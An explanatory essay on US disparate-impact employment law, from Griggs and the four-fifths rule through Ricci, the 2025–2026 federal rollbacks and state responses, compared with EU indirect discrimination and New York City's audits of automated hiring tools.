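The Supreme Court made disparate impact part of US employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power had confined black workers at a North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. When it opened the other departments to them, it required a high school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for the better jobs. The rule was the same for everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. Under current law, a case like this has three steps.

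1. **The gap.** The employee shows that a particular practice causes a difference between groups. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of black candidates passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's.
2. **The justification.** The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". Duke Power had adopted its requirements without studying whether they predicted good work, and employees without diplomas were doing the jobs well.
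3. **The alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice that would produce a smaller gap.

Duke Power lost at the second step. The Court described the third in 1975, and Congress put all three into Title VII in 1991.

Because of the gap, the employer must explain its procedure, and if the explanation is good enough, the gap can stay. The Supreme Court wrote in *Griggs* that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, but wanted employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". Title VII also states that employers don't have to give any group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance.

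An employer can face a discrimination claim over a test even if its overall results are equal. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates for promotion and 80% of white candidates passed a written test. The state then promoted a larger share of all the black candidates (23%) than of the white ones (14%). The Supreme Court still let black candidates who had failed the test challenge it, because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other black employees didn't help those who had failed.

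Title VII wouldn't apply to the awards committee, because the committee isn't an employer and the type of school isn't a protected trait, but the same method could be used. Critics would point to the gap between schools, the committee would have to show that raw scores predict success at university, and critics could then offer the adjusted score as an alternative that predicts it equally well. This would help the member who thinks the test is inaccurate much more than it would help the member who objects to unfair school funding, because the committee could probably keep using an accurate test however unequal the schools were.

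Since 1991, Congress has also barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different pass marks, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't add 10 points to one racial group's scores, even to correct an error in the test.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for how large a gap should prompt questions. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact.

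Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 60 men and 21 women. The hiring rate is 30% for men and 21% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the employer should expect to have to justify its procedure.

Hiring three more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80, so an employer can easily fall on either side of the line by chance. The Guidelines allow for this by letting agencies disregard a larger gap based on small numbers and act on a smaller one that is statistically and practically significant.

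The ratio also depends on whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass a test, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.84, which is above the threshold, but women fail four times as often as men.

### New Haven's promotion exams

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to decide which firefighters to promote to lieutenant and captain. These were the results.

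| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | 1.00 |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | 1.00 |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 |

Every ratio was well below 0.80, and the gap was wider among candidates who could be promoted immediately. The number of vacancies and the city's rule for filling them limited that group to the top 10 scorers for lieutenant and the top nine for captain. Seventeen of these 19 were white, two were Hispanic and none was black.

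The city feared that black and Hispanic firefighters would sue over disparate impact, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued the city for disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The majority held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which counts as disparate treatment even if the motive is to avoid a lawsuit. An employer may do this only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large racial gap in results is not enough, because the employer would be liable only if the test was unrelated to the job or if it had turned down an equally good alternative with less impact. The majority found no strong evidence of either. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg,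 writing for the dissenters, thought the city had good reason to doubt the exams and noted that other cities used methods that produced smaller gaps.

The majority still let employers consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. So an employer can think about group outcomes while setting the rules, but has much less freedom to do so once it knows who did well. This seems right for the firefighters who had studied for months under announced rules. It is less helpful to an employer that discovers a flaw only by looking at the results.

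The exam's choice of metric was also disputed. The city's contract with the firefighters' union required the written part to count for 60% of the score and the oral part for 40%. Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, had the highest oral mark of the 77 candidates for lieutenant but came 24th overall. He sued over the weights, and in 2011 an appeals court ruled that *Ricci* didn't bar his suit.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

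On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order told agencies to give such cases low priority and told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on the subject. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact in their own enforcement.

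In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, a separate section of the 1964 Act that covers organisations receiving federal money. In July 2026 the Education Department announced that it would treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it argued that such cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race.

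The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department issued on June 9, is the fullest statement of the government's position. It concludes that the EEOC's approach, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The EEOC has since withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action and, on October 28, its guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records. It has also sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

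The EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *EEOC Proposes Rescission of Annual Data Reporting; Comments Requested* (2026). Without those reports, people outside a company would find it harder to notice a gap.

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, and only Congress can remove it. The law firm Husch Blackwell stresses in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend the statute, override the Supreme Court or bind federal judges. Employees can still bring their own lawsuits. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, complained to the EEOC that delivery quotas left no time for toilet stops and so harmed women more than men. The EEOC closed her complaint under its new policy, and in October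 2025 she sued the agency, arguing that it has a legal duty to investigate.

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, covering housing and lending as well as employment. New York wrote the disparate-impact standard into its Human Rights Law the same month. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers, regardless of intent, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits. A national employer may therefore face a state investigation over a hiring test even if the EEOC takes no action.

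### The arguments about disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel argues mainly that the threat of lawsuits gives employers an incentive to hire by race. Nearly every hiring rule affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer could be sued. To show that a test is valid under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the method. Quietly hiring by race to adjust the numbers may be cheaper. In the Office's view, the government would then be pressing employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. New Haven is its main example.

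It therefore proposes to keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. Employers would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Courts would presume that common requirements are related to the job. The employee would have to prove what caused the gap and that an alternative would work equally well.

Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that Title VII has never been only about motive, because since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the Office gives no evidence that the law pushes employers into deciding by race. They add that the majority in *Ricci* had already reconciled the two kinds of claim, while the Office relies on a separate opinion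 by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also worry that employers will use untested AI screening tools. The National Women's Law Center predicts in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the changes would make it easier to exclude capable workers.

The complaint about evidence goes a little too far, since New Haven did throw out its test results for fear of a lawsuit. But one city's decision doesn't show how often this happens, and *Ricci* already makes it illegal in most cases. An employer that fears a lawsuit can also check whether its test works, which is what the law was supposed to encourage.

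The Office's alternative also has a problem, because its examples of requirements that courts should presume to be job-related include aptitude tests and high school diplomas, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but under the Office's approach an employer with a better history and the same untested diploma rule would probably win.

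Much of this dispute is about who should lose when nobody knows whether a test measures the right thing. Under *Griggs* the employer loses, because it chose the test and can best study it, while under the Office's reading the employee loses, because the Office thinks wrongly suspecting employers leads to quotas. People who disagree about how often hiring tests are bad, or how often employers resort to quotas, will also disagree about who should lose.

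### Which comparison shows harm?

The Supreme Court has now taken a case that closely resembles the dispute over the 10 points. It agreed on October 19, 2026 to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland, according to PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that pupils qualify for a lottery through standardised tests, and that those at more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the affluent schools, and their share of places fell after the county first took school poverty into account.

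A group of parents argues that the county designed the policy to admit more black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. Because they rely on the Constitution, they have to prove intent, not just unequal results. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans' share of admitted pupils was still no lower than their share of applicants.

Whether the policy harmed a group depends on the comparison used. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants, and its share of places falls from 60% to 45%. Its share of places is still larger than its share of applicants, but it has lost a quarter of the places it would have received under the old rule. The appeals court compared places with applicants, and the parents say that isn't enough. Which comparison is right depends on whether the old rule was a fair starting point, and the two sides disagree about that.

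The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the same adjustment for school poverty would be legal in a district that wanted to help poor pupils but suspect in one that wanted a different racial mix. A district may well want both. The Court's decision could also affect employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

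### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of a given racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". The rule is still lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives apply much the same test to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

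EU law differs from US law in two relevant ways. A person who claims direct discrimination may rely on how someone else "would be treated", so they don't need a real comparator. Indirect discrimination covers rules that "would" cause a disadvantage, so people can prove it without statistics, and no EU directive contains a four-fifths rule. This helps people who work in small firms or belong to small groups, but judges have less guidance on how much disadvantage is too much.

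The EU's Court of Justice still has to decide who is comparable. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, while meters elsewhere were at about eye level. The company said that people in the district had often tampered with the meters. The Court held that all the company's customers in the town were in principle in a comparable situation, whichever district they lived in. Tampering could still count as a justification, but the company would have to prove that it needed to mount the meters so high. The woman who brought the case kept a shop in the district and wasn't Roma, but the Court let her claim because the practice affected her too.

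*Test-Achats* (2011) concerned whether insurers could charge men and women different premiums when their risks differed. EU governments had doubted that men and women were comparable in this respect. The Court held that comparability depends on the purpose of the law in question, and that this law assumed they were comparable. It reached this conclusion without finding that men and women pose equal risks, because EU legislators had already decided that the difference shouldn't count. Since December 2012, insurers have not been able to use sex to set individual premiums on new contracts.

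The requirement that a rule be "necessary" is also much stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's "rational, convenient, or helpful". A European employer that could reach the same aim with a less harmful rule should lose, even if its existing rule is sensible.

### Publishing the ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, takes a lighter approach to hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool on them.

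The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. If the highest share is 60%, for white men, and 36% of Hispanic women score above the median, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.60.

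An employer could publish that 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, which sets no passing score. In effect, the city requires only the first step of a *Griggs* case, since nobody has to show that the tool predicts good work or look for a better one. But a rejected candidate could use a low published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit under another law, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

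New York City's rules cover a hiring tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or uses no covered tool.

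The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters didn't reach the right place.
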